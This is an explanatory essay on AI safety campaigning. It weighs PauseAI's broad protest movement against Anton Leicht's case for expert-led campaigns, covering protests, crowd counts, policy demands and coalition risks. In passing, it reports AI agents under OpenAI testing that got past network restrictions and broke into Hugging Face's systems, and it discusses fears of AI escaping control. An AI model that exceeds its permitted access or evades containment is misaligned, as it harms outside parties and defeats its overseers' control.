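# Public movements and prominent-figure campaigns for AI safety: which can be kept on course, and what mistakes cost

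## Two ways of campaigning for AI safety

AI safety campaigners try to persuade governments and companies to slow, regulate or halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence. They disagree about method. Some favour small campaigns in which scientists, executives and other well-known people make the case. Others want a broad public movement with marches, petitions and local groups. Critics of a broad movement say that nobody can hold it to agreed goals and that its members' mistakes will hurt the cause.

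Both camps fear that AI companies will build superintelligence, the campaigners' term for systems more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to control it. Such a system would not need to be malicious to be dangerous. In November 2026, the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak quoted a marcher named Chris, who worried that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity while gathering power and doing "whatever it thinks it's been programmed to do". Campaigners differ on how likely that is. Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold and now volunteers as a campaigner, believes it could happen within two years, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. According to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, Joseph Miller, who runs the protest group PauseAI UK, does not expect extinction, because he thinks people will see the danger and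 stop.

Campaigns also differ in their policy ask, the specific measure each demands. Advocates working within governments have pressed for safety testing and for rules that make companies more transparent. The protest groups want a pause, meaning a halt to developing more capable general-purpose AI, in most versions under an international treaty. PauseAI, an international network of these groups, wants a worldwide moratorium on training the most capable systems, with means of verification and a standing body to enforce it. Two of its members, da Rui and Fournes, call the pause an instrument in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* and write that they would back a better one if it emerged. Under the charter that PauseAI Global (2026) adopted in March, the halt would last only until binding international safety standards are in place.

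### The inside game and the outside game

Campaigners speak of an inside game, seeking change from within institutions through briefings, drafting and jobs, and an outside game, putting pressure on those institutions through protests, petitions and votes. AI safety began with the inside game. Its advocates took research jobs at the leading AI companies, government jobs where they could influence legislation, and positions at think tanks, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* in the AI news publication Transformer.

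The most likely explanation is the kind of people who worried first. Many were researchers with a technical argument that few members of the public had heard, so they could offer expertise but had no large group of supporters to mobilize. They were also not inclined to protest. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate American group PauseAI US, has said its demonstrations are small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

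The inside game also got results. Transformer credits it with the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, the British government's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Trump administration later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour the industry. Some campaigners concluded that without voters' support they would lose to that kind of money, however good their briefings were.

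A public movement usually plays the outside game. It consists of many people and groups, mostly volunteers, who campaign together in public and whom no single body employs or commands. A prominent-figure campaign relies on the standing of a few experts, executives or celebrities, and usually works through letters, statements, essays and briefings. Either kind of campaign can use either approach. Famous scientists who publish an open letter are playing the outside game, and a volunteer who meets her member of parliament is playing the inside game.

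Real campaigns mix the two types, as PauseAI does. It took its name from a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, and its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). In the institute's *Holly Elmore*, Elmore said she saw her chance after the letter appeared. PauseAI UK's press release for its February 2026 march quoted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, whom the group had met that week.

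Da Rui and Fournes describe the mixture with a scheme from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, who argued that lasting movements need four roles filled at once. In their version, "citizens", including eminent scientists, make concern respectable. "Reformers", such as the policy organisations ControlAI and MIRI, brief politicians and draft proposals. "Change agents" organise the public, and "rebels" use defiance to force the issue onto the agenda. Da Rui and Fournes place PauseAI among the change agents, though they admit that most readers would see protesters as rebels. They also acknowledge that Moyer's scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb. If it is roughly right, the quarrel is over how to divide money among the roles and who should speak for the cause.

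### Four things to keep under control

Controllability is how far the people who start a campaign can keep it to what they agreed on. It has four parts, and a campaign can lose one and still keep another.

The first part is the campaign's goals. Africanews reported in *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* that the organisers of a September 2026 march asked for a pause and a treaty, while some participants also raised the energy consumption of data centres. Mixed complaints at one march don't change the campaign's goals. If complaints about electricity displaced the demand for a pause over several years, that would be drift, a gradual movement away from the original goal. If people with a different goal took over the campaign, that would be capture.

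Organisers do not choose who delivers the message the public hears. Chris, the marcher in November, twice told the reporter that his own argument sounded like science fiction. This was honest, but a press officer would not have chosen it as a quotation.

Tactics are even harder to control when several groups share a cause. In autumn 2026, members of Pull the Plug, a newer British group, got into a London hotel where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to address a dinner. They unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, calls such direct action "extremely counterproductive". PauseAI can forbid its own volunteers to take part in it, but it has no such authority over Pull the Plug, with which PauseAI UK had marched seven months before the hotel protest.

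The last part is a campaign's associations, meaning the people and acts that outsiders connect with it. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026, Fortune profiled PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate protest group, as organisations facing questions. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told the magazine it is "easy to conflate all of these groups".

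Organisers probably have the most control over a movement's goals and the least over its associations. They can write a goal into a charter, and PauseAI had a code of conduct for protesters from its first demonstration, but they can't control whom strangers or reporters link them with. Prominent people have a similar problem, because whoever writes an open letter controls its text but not what the signatories say a month later.

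A slip-up is an act or statement that harms a campaign and comes from someone linked to it, whether or not they are a member. It can be anything from a factual error to violence. Some cases are hard to classify because people can disagree about whether they did harm. In September 2026 a Pull the Plug activist climbed on a chair at an AI conference in London and denounced the industry. Her speech drew 153,000 likes on Instagram and coverage in the Washington Post. By Fournes's reasoning the protest was a mistake, because disruption lets AI companies portray their critics as criminals, but Pull the Plug could fairly call it their best publicity so far.

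### How the protest groups grew

According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. On 23 May it held its first protest outside a Microsoft office in Brussels, a target chosen because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. PauseAI (2023) asked governments for a summit on the risks of AI and for a pause until they were prepared. Five members attended the protest, according to a Politico report that a blog reposted as *Rag tag group* (2023). Miller and one other campaigner held the first British protest later that year, outside Google DeepMind's London office.

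More than one organisation now uses the name PauseAI. PauseAI lists PauseAI UK as a company incorporated in December 2023 and PauseAI US as a California non-profit registered in January 2024. The American group has its own leadership and approach, and da Rui and Fournes state that they do not speak for it.

In May 2024, a week before an AI summit in Seoul, PauseAI announced protests in 14 cities. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) covered the London protest, and KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* covered the one in San Francisco. Very few people took part. A larger London protest followed in June 2025, when PauseAI UK accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Later that year, a few activists went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices because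 he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore.

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Marchers demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Harry Atkinson had set up Pull the Plug only a few months earlier, according to Transformer's report from the march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

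Two events in the summer of 2026 then did more for recruitment than any march. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". After the Hugging Face break-in, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week, and they reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The figures come from an early October Guardian report, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted and srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* summarised in Croatian. Foot wrote of "tens of thousands" joining within days of Coxon's warning. The two figures can hardly measure the same thing, and joining a mailing list takes much less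 commitment than volunteering.

Crowds grew more slowly than sign-ups. The San Francisco march of 17 September, which Trazzi helped to organise, went from OpenAI's headquarters past Anthropic's offices to City Hall, where protesters asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency. On the way it passed a technology conference that had brought some 43,000 people to the city. In November PauseAI UK marched in London again. The Turkish agency Anadolu and the Russian agency TASS seem to have covered the same demonstration but gave different crowd counts. The TASS count appears in Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*.

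| Protest | Organisers' count | Press count |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels, May 2023 | – | *Rag tag group*: 5 |
| London, 2023 | Miller, in Foot: 2 | – |
| London, May 2024 | – | ReadWrite: about 20 |
| San Francisco, May 2024 | – | KQED: about a dozen |
| London, June 2025 | PauseAI's event page: 129 | Transformer: "a few dozen" |
| London, February 2026 | PauseAI: more than 300; Pull the Plug: 500 over the day | Transformer: about 300 at the peak |
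| San Francisco, September 2026 | – | Africanews: "dozens" |
| London, November 2026 | – | Yeni Şafak: "hundreds"; Подмосковье сегодня: about 1,000 |

PauseAI UK claims, in *One year of PauseAI UK*, that attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. Attendance has grown, but the rate depends on which count is used for the June 2025 protest. If 129 people came in June and 300 in February 2026, attendance doubled about every six and a half months. If the reporter's "few dozen" for June meant 40, it doubled in less than three months. Some of the February crowd came from Pull the Plug and smaller groups, so the attendance figure overstates how many people PauseAI UK can bring out by itself.

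The forecast is almost as hard to test. A commenter on the post calculated that 300 marchers in early 2026 should become 600 by October, and the same rate gives a little over 700 by late November. The TASS figure would be higher than that, while Anadolu's "hundreds" could be higher or lower. At this pace, a march of one million people, which is part of one of PauseAI UK's scenarios for success, would happen near the end of 2032. Da Rui and Fournes, however, expect some event to trigger a surge far beyond the movement's standing membership, and are not counting on steady doubling. They want an organisation in place to take in the newcomers.

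The next large event is in London on 5 December 2026, where Pull the Plug has called a "major national demonstration" (*Let People Control AI*). The form on the group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* page invites people to join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The grievances listed above the form include misinformation, surveillance, copyright and damage to the environment, but not superintelligence.

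## The case for small campaigns led by experts and prominent people

Critics of movement building had predicted something much like a march whose sign-up form mentions copyright and surveillance but not superintelligence. The fullest statement of their case is Anton Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and writes about the politics of AI. He has ties to the field he criticises, as his *About* page lists past funding from Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work. The forum essay *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* reaches a similar conclusion more tentatively. It leans towards persuading policymakers and experts, but says some people may do more good by talking to the public.

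Leicht wrote because several projects seemed to him to be moving toward building a public movement. PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind had made national news, and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had begun steering recruits into movement building. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people in AI safety, and Nate Soares were two weeks from publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Leicht wants experts to talk to policymakers, and he counts a famous expert who sets out to rouse the public as a movement builder too, so he is not defending every campaign that a prominent person leads.

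He opposes organisations that set out to create public engagement as a strategy, but he does not object to people forming their own views on AI. When a critic in the comments accused him of wanting to keep the public out, he answered that anyone may take part.

### Demands that go out of date

Leicht starts from the premise that nobody yet knows which policies would make advanced AI safe, so the policies worth asking for keep changing. His example is a movement that demands a limit on training at 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The total used in training is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 of these operations a second without a break, would reach 10^25 in just under twelve days.

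If a movement had formed around that limit in 2023, Leicht thinks its demand would be unworkable today, as would a demand to stop at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023. The limit protects people only while training computation is a good measure of how dangerous a model is, and Leicht names three things that can undermine that protection. First, developers can get better answers by using more computation at inference, when the finished model runs, and this doesn't count towards the training total. Second, they can improve a model through post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Third, as Chinese models become more competitive, a limit that binds only Western companies misses more of the systems it was meant to cover.

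A policy organisation with a small expert staff could drop the number and draft something better, which would be harder for volunteers who had marched for that number. In Leicht's model, people in a movement commit to a vague idea and a specific ask, then judge their success by progress on the ask. If leaders change the ask, some members feel betrayed and the group splits. If leaders keep it to avoid a split, the movement goes on campaigning for a policy that no longer helps.

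This objection works better against a numerical limit than against a pause, because a pause makes sense at any stage of the technology. Da Rui and Fournes are open to other instruments, but PauseAI has not yet had to find out whether its volunteers would follow them. A treaty would also have to define which training runs it bans, probably with a figure like Leicht's, and campaigners would then have to decide how attached they were to that figure.

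A movement can change its demands more easily when everyone can see whether it is getting closer to its goal. Leicht compares AI safety with road safety. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they can see from the number of road deaths whether the last measure worked and whether they need another. AI safety has no such number, so if the chance of extinction fell from, say, 10% to 5%, campaigners would see no change in anything they could count.

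A protest movement might even win changes that make AI more dangerous. Protesters would probably celebrate if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally. But in *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a ChinaTalk interview from the summer of 2026, Leicht said the scenarios he finds most frightening involve someone stealing such a model or the company losing control of it.

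Campaigners could count incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in instead. That count would be a worse measure than road deaths, because it depends on what companies disclose, and a year with few reported incidents would not show that a catastrophe had become less likely. People could at least see a pause happen, though they would not know how much safer it had made them. This seems to be the firmest premise in Leicht's argument.

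Leicht also compares AI safety with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. That campaign succeeded because it had one large, simple demand that people could support for very different reasons. It could not then move its supporters to another cause, and he cites the weak results of UKIP, the main anti-EU party, in the years after the 2016 referendum. He thinks AI safety is worse placed because its usual demands, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, are too modest to get anyone to protest. This applies less to PauseAI, whose proposed worldwide moratorium is at least as ambitious as leaving the EU.

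One commenter replied that populist movements survive changes in their demands very well. Less than a decade after the Brexit referendum, the commenter said, the same coalition had reassembled under the same leader (presumably Nigel Farage, who led UKIP before the referendum and has since led Reform UK). It had similar grievances about migration and control, and now claimed that elites had thwarted Brexit. On this view, a pause movement could keep enlarging its demands and blame each failure on AI elites.

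The example counts against Leicht's claim that movements cannot change course. It is less reassuring for safety advocates, because the grievances that held those voters together outlasted the policy. The commenter thought the point strengthened Leicht's conclusion, since demands that keep growing rarely make good policy.

### More popular causes nearby

Leicht doubts that anyone can build a large movement on fear of losing control of AI, a fear that has not become a political platform despite years of magazine covers. He expects organisers to recruit people who are worried about their jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies, because these worries are easier to explain and lead to more obvious demands. If the leaders then struggle to tell members what to do about superintelligence, he expects the movement to take up the other causes' demands instead, and those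 causes eventually to dominate it. He thinks the approach of a populist American presidential election in 2028 makes this more likely.

The people in such a coalition can want incompatible things. Transformer saw little cohesion between Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, towns fighting a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity. Leicht gave ChinaTalk an example. If unemployment reached 10%, he expects voters would want AI out of the workplace, and a ban on deploying it would satisfy them. Companies could obey the ban and keep building stronger models for their own use. The coalition would have won, but members who joined out of fear of superintelligence might be worse off than before.

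In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, written that month, Leicht predicted that safety advocates would be the weakest members of any coalition behind such a law, because the other interests have bigger lobbies and more voters. Leicht expected provisions that mattered only to safety advocates, such as a ban on exporting chips, to be dropped first in bargaining. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* similarly called safety concerns "a very junior partner". It also noted that the bill did not define "safe" and offered no route to an international treaty.

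Still, the bill did include an export ban. A comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to his essay, quotes Sanders's summary, which says advanced chips could not go to countries without laws against "existential risks". Safety advocates therefore got more into the first draft than a junior partner might be expected to. But a clause is easy to include in a bill with virtually no chance of becoming law, which was Transformer's assessment of this one. Leicht's prediction was about what would survive negotiation, and it can't be judged yet because no negotiation has taken place.

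Leicht thinks a movement that had drifted would be weak proof that voters want something done. To persuade a politician, a policy group has to promise that voters will reward a particular act. If the movement only wants AI "regulated", the politician can satisfy it with an easier law that does little about catastrophic risk.

### Harm to other campaigns

The argument so far suggests that a movement would be useless to AI safety. Leicht goes further and argues that it would damage the genuine public support and expert credibility the field already has.

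Public support could suffer from charges of astroturfing, or presenting paid or centrally organised support as spontaneous. Leicht's example is the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike down in the summer of 2025. The broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had voiced popular hostility to the moratorium, and its supporters had no good answer because senators believed the hostility was real. Leicht argues that if safety groups had spent the previous year organising the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the opposition back to them.

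Some movement builders told Leicht this does not matter, because a vote counts whatever prompted it. He answers that politicians treat activists as a sample of the electorate. A senator gains little from 5,000 anti-AI votes, but 5,000 people who call unprompted suggest that many more feel the same way. If a donor paid to recruit and train the callers, their number is much weaker evidence of what the electorate thinks. Leicht thinks that once the funding became public, politicians would discount the spontaneous callers too.

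This is an empirical claim about politicians, and the moratorium is weak evidence for it. PauseAI campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht thinks it escaped the charge only because its contribution was tiny beside Bannon's, so the episode can't show what would have happened to a larger effort. He also reports that senior officials in the Trump administration were already dismissing advice they could link to the big safety funders. Expert groups faced the same suspicion before any large movement existed.

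Fear of astroturfing makes it harder to guard against capture. Organisers could do so by choosing the leaders, writing the messages and training the volunteers, but the more they do this, the more the movement looks as if a donor bought it.

Expert groups would also take the blame for a movement's excesses. Few people outside the field know its arguments, so a protest may be the first thing they hear about AI safety. Opponents could then use any foolish remark or disruptive stunt against policy organisations that had nothing to do with it, and shared donors would make it easy to link them. Leicht cites the precedent of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and convicted fraudster who had given money to AI safety causes. His downfall did hurt the field, which supports the claim that blame spreads. But Bankman-Fried was a rich man with access to politicians, and no movement had recruited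 him, so small campaigns that depend on a few prominent people are open to the same damage.

A well-known counterargument is the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups can change support for its moderate ones, sometimes increasing it because the moderates look reasonable by comparison. Leicht accepts that much research finds this benefit, as long as the public can tell the groups apart. He doubts the public could tell them apart when the same donors fund both.

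In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht added that there was no moderate wing for the data centre bill to help. Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, who might have offered a milder version, rejected the whole idea within hours. He thinks a milder version would be dangerous anyway. A weak climate law still cuts some emissions, but a US pause without a treaty could push chips, money and researchers to countries with less democratic oversight.

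### Risks that officials handle unprompted

Campaigners who do without public pressure need officials to act for other reasons. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* gives some grounds for expecting this, arguing that bureaucrats have quietly dealt with the best-handled risks, such as biological weapons and asteroid impacts, without popular demand. The same seemed true of most early American action on AI, including President Biden's executive order and the limits on chip exports. Officials have their own reasons to act, since they want to avoid later scandals and keep the country strong and prosperous.

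The approach should also be faster, because talking to a few hundred policymakers takes less time than changing the minds of an electorate. Speed matters if dangerous systems are only a few years away. The writer also expects a better discussion, because it is hard to speak to millions of people without demagoguery and false claims. And an issue that few voters follow is less likely to split them into parties for and against safety.

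Another argument is that a campaign that waits for the public to become alarmed may wait too long, because most people respond to harms they can see. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that pandemics and asteroids come in many sizes, so a small one is likely to arrive first and serve as a warning. AI that escapes human control may be all or nothing, with no smaller disaster first.

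Some experimental evidence suggests that it is hard to mobilise people around AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports that political messages about AI's economic effects changed people's policy preferences but made them less willing to take political action. But those messages were about jobs and automation. The surge in PauseAI's sign-ups after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's warning suggests that some people do respond to the risk of extinction before AI has killed anyone.

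The weakness of the technocratic case is its choice of precedents. One is asteroid risk, where no industry lobbies against action. Its examples of politicians cooperating on issues the public ignores are corn subsidies and copyright extensions, both of which gave an organised industry something it wanted. On AI, the organised industry is mostly on the other side, with Leading the Future's money behind it. Officials who handle asteroid risk well without public scrutiny may not resist that kind of pressure under the same conditions.

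The technocrats got a better example in 2026. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Leicht for ChinaTalk, said the administration had publicly committed to doing nothing about AI, then intervened dramatically after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model frightened it. In Leicht's account, which gives voters no role, banks took their fears to the Treasury, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became heavily involved.

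But the resulting policy was not very precise. Leicht complained that it was built too closely around hacking. Giving defenders early access to a model makes sense when they can use the time to repair their software, but nobody could stockpile vaccines against every pathogen that an equivalent model for biology might design. Officials had little expertise beforehand, so they overreacted to the first danger that reached them. One of Leicht's main charges against public movements is that they lead to imprecise policy, but here a few alarmed officials produced it without a movement.

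The forum writer concedes that climate activism has arguably succeeded even though the danger from climate change lies mostly in the future, and that AI became politically divisive without any mass campaign. The writer is also undecided on whether mass movements have done more good than harm overall.

### Separate groups with narrow causes

Leicht still wants experts to have some public support. He proposes a varied set of organisations that can each credibly speak for one constituency, meaning an organised group of voters whom politicians can identify and expect to remember an issue at elections. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by backing legislation against child sexual abuse material. Other groups might speak for workers worried about automation or artists worried about copyright.

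He thinks a group with one narrow issue is harder to capture, because its members joined for that issue and the group has less need to change its focus. He also thinks that if such a group embarrasses itself, it does less damage to AI safety organisations, because the public does not think of it as an AI safety group. The groups could still support each other from one political fight to the next.

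This arrangement seems less likely to produce policy on the danger that worries safety advocates most. Young people campaigning against abusive images have no particular reason to care how a company tests an unreleased model for signs that it might escape control. They can help defeat a bad bill, as a mixed coalition did with the moratorium, but someone else has to propose what policy to adopt, which Leicht would leave to experts. The arrangement also offers only partial protection against accusations of astroturfing, since a reporter could trace a youth group's money to a safety donor as easily as a protest group's.

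*Press Play To Continue* sets out what he hopes the experts would achieve. Governments would first require transparency, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and hire people able to use the information. They would then build up a closely supervised market of independent assessors to check companies' promises. They would wait for the assessors' findings before passing narrower laws to fix the problems. This order suits his premise that the policies worth asking for keep changing, because it delays the most specific demands until people know more. The plan also assumes there is time for all three steps, which campaigners who expect superintelligence within two years would dispute.

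### Where Leicht stood in 2026

Leicht still opposes a popular movement, though he has become more open to slowing AI down. In *Seductive Salience*, from April 2026, he wrote that a popular movement for a pause "seems doomed to fail". He accepted that public attention works well for blocking bills, and that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, will never pass without it. He also called it rational for advocates to seek attention if companies refuse every compromise. But he argued that policies that need precision, such as frontier safety rules and treaties, should be kept away from public attention for as long as possible.

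He admitted that the democratic objection to this worries him a great deal. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term and then let voters judge the result. That is a reasonable defence of a delay, but it is less convincing if the important decisions cannot be reversed, as many safety advocates expect.

By the autumn, leading AI executives were calling for the industry to "pace" its work, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking for the tools to do so. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, from November, Leicht still called a pause a blunder but wrote that pacing "seems different", because it means choosing a speed and adjusting it as institutions catch up. He had already told ChinaTalk that there could be a good version of a coordinated slowdown.

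He supports something close to the prominent-figure model, with executives and employees making the appeal and specialists working out the terms. Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, from September, lists what a slowdown would require. Companies must agree on a standard and a way to check compliance, perhaps through independent evaluators working inside each company. The government must then accept that pacing is desirable, remove legal barriers to cooperation and bind any company that refuses to join. The paper notes that President Trump had indicated he was not interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

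## The case for a broad public movement

The slowdown that Leicht and Singer describe needs a government willing to bind reluctant companies, and they saw little sign of one. People who want a public movement think this is the problem to work on. They think experts already have convincing arguments and detailed proposals, but only a large number of voters can give politicians a reason to take a risk on them.

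They disagree about what sort of movement could do this. PauseAI wants people to unite behind one demand, a pause, and hopes to grow without losing control of that demand. Others would build a broad coalition around people's existing objections to AI, such as the threat to their jobs. They doubt that fear of superintelligence will ever draw large crowds, and they accept less control over the coalition's goals so that it can be larger.

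### The legislator who agreed

PauseAI's argument starts with an imaginary scene in Brussels. An expert briefs a member of the European Parliament (MEP), who comes away believing that AI could cause a catastrophe and that something should be done. She does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting, and her constituents never write to her about it. Da Rui and Fournes then ask readers to imagine the same briefing after voters have spent six months telling her that they care about the issue and will remember it at an election. That pressure makes it politically possible for her to act.

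PauseAI says that at its February 2026 conference in the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, an MEP, agreed with its campaigners but asked for more public support. This is PauseAI's own account of one politician, and her request may have been a polite way of declining. Still, few voters seem to contact politicians about AI. A volunteer for PauseAI Australia recalled in the comments that a politician's staffer claimed no constituent had ever raised it. The volunteer found this implausible because surveys showed widespread worry, and only later accepted that most worried people don't contact anyone.

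Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, offers another reason for politicians' caution by comparing them to fund managers. A manager who loses money when the whole market falls can tell clients that everyone lost, but one who loses money alone has no such excuse, and the clients leave. Politicians with an unusual worry would also be alone if they voiced it, so they keep it private. If enough respectable people voice the same worry, a politician no longer risks much by joining them.

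Da Rui and Fournes list five things a pause would need: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites that pausing is responsible, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready for use, and an organisation able to turn a sudden crisis into political action. They leave elite agreement and the technical framework mostly to experts and policy organisations, and think PauseAI can supply the rest.

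Political will in the major powers looks like the hardest of these for PauseAI to deliver, because its federation has no organised presence in Asia and PauseAI US is a separate body. One commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to go through if it came from American rather than Australian policymakers, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Da Rui and Fournes answer that some government has to convene the talks, as Britain did for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and that other governments need domestic support to make joining worthwhile.

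Governments also sometimes act without public pressure. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, pointed to the US government's ban on Anthropic's Fable model, which no visible constituency had demanded. Fournes conceded the point and narrowed his claim. He argued that a ban one executive imposes overnight without public support can be undone overnight by another, whereas a pause has to last for years against the interests of a powerful industry. Da Rui and Fournes similarly concede that governments agreed to an international moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but they think AI is different because companies and states have so much more to gain from continuing. The remaining claim is that governments can restrict AI without public pressure but may not keep a restriction in place for long. This is weaker than the Brussels scene suggests, but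 easier to believe.

### What politicians notice

Da Rui and Fournes take their account of what impresses politicians from Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements. Tilly held that political leaders notice a movement when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthiness means the members come across as respectable people with a serious case. Unity means they ask for the same thing, and commitment means they give something up for the cause, such as their time.

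In PauseAI's plan, experienced volunteers who meet politicians supply most of the worthiness. Other supporters add numbers, describe the same problem and solution, and show commitment by writing letters. Da Rui and Fournes are not worried that many of these letters will be clumsy, because they think a representative pays less attention to the prose than to how many people worked out whom to write to and thought about what to say.

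One of PauseAI's tools does not fit that theory well. Activoice lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute, without having to look up whom to write to or think for long about what to say. Such emails add to the numbers, but they show little commitment, and a politician's staff can probably tell. A single letter sometimes achieves more. One volunteer in Tasmania wrote to an MP, who offered a meeting.

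PauseAI relies more on personal ties to find committed people. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having ties to other participants and earlier organising experience. PauseAI therefore wants each organiser to train more organisers, who then recruit people they know.

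Tilly's list also helps explain why movement builders split into two camps, because it is hard to have both unity and numbers. A group that insists on one demand and one reason for it will probably stay small, while a group that accepts people with many grievances may sound divided. PauseAI US tries to insist on the demand while accepting different reasons for it. Felix de Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that it welcomes anyone concerned about AI who agrees with its proposed solutions.

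### Pressure from outside

Elmore made the case for a broad public movement in 2023, when many AI safety researchers doubted that protest had any place in their field. She thought the field was using only half the available methods. It had relied on working within existing institutions because the public dismissed AI risk as science fiction, and it had not adjusted when the public stopped doing so.

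Elmore's model is the campaign for farm animals. The Humane League, an animal welfare group, asks food companies for voluntary welfare commitments, but it also holds protests. More radical groups, such as Direct Action Everywhere, may break into a farm at night and film what they find. Companies make commitments because the alternative is worse for them. Elmore saw no comparable threat to AI companies. The Alignment Research Center wanted to evaluate their models and had to worry that the companies would deny it access. She suggested that with enough public pressure, the companies might beg the centre to test their models.

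She also saw the slowness of regulation, usually a drawback, as an advantage. American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to assess the environmental effects of certain construction projects. A delay that long would be very welcome if superintelligence might be only five years away.

Elmore also worried that insiders depend on the companies they are trying to restrain. People who need a company's salary or access to its models may come to share the company's view that only its own technology can make AI safe. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger says many of his colleagues feel they must work in industry to study the best models, though some employees report having little more access than academics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, who compared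 this arrangement to people "super concerned about climate change" founding the three biggest oil companies. Volunteers have no such ties, so they can criticise every company equally, but they know less about what happens inside the companies.

Moyer's four roles are a more detailed version of Elmore's division between inside and outside. Moyer thought a movement tends to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others. Da Rui and Fournes think AI safety is short of change agents, the people who organise the public, and want to keep them distinct from rebels. PauseAI uses protests to show how many people care and how serious they are, while trying to look mainstream. Some in the industry already portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants. Da Rui and Fournes argue that if the public saw PauseAI as rebels, it would lose credibility and other people would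 find it harder to admit they were worried.

In practice, outsiders and insiders can hinder each other. PauseAI US tells people at AI companies that working there is morally wrong. One commenter, whom Elmore had criticised for attending a conference with Anthropic employees, complained that her personal attacks made it hard for others in AI safety to work with her group. A member of her staff defended confronting people over such work. In the animal welfare example, insiders benefit from the pressure outsiders put on companies, but here some of the pressure fell on the insiders themselves.

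### Why "pause" is the message

Elmore answers the complaint that protesters' demands are too vague by distinguishing the spirit of a law from its letter. Advocates say what a law should achieve and show that voters want it. Specialists can suggest mechanisms, but legislatures debate and amend every bill, so no campaigner controls the final wording. A public message therefore has to keep its meaning when people who may not understand it well simplify it.

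She thinks "pause" does this best because people who misunderstand it are unlikely to turn it into something dangerous. "Align AI" refers to a technical problem that few voters could describe, and some proposals for solving it involve making AI more capable. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A call for a pause also shifts the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that a system is safe to build before building it.

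The demand for a pause was also popular. In the week after the open letter of March 2023, between 58% and 61% of American adults told the polling firm YouGov they supported a pause on AI research, depending on the question's wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51% support. After companies fought SB 1047, a fairly mild Californian safety bill, and the governor vetoed it, some advocates concluded that asking for less than a pause would gain them nothing.

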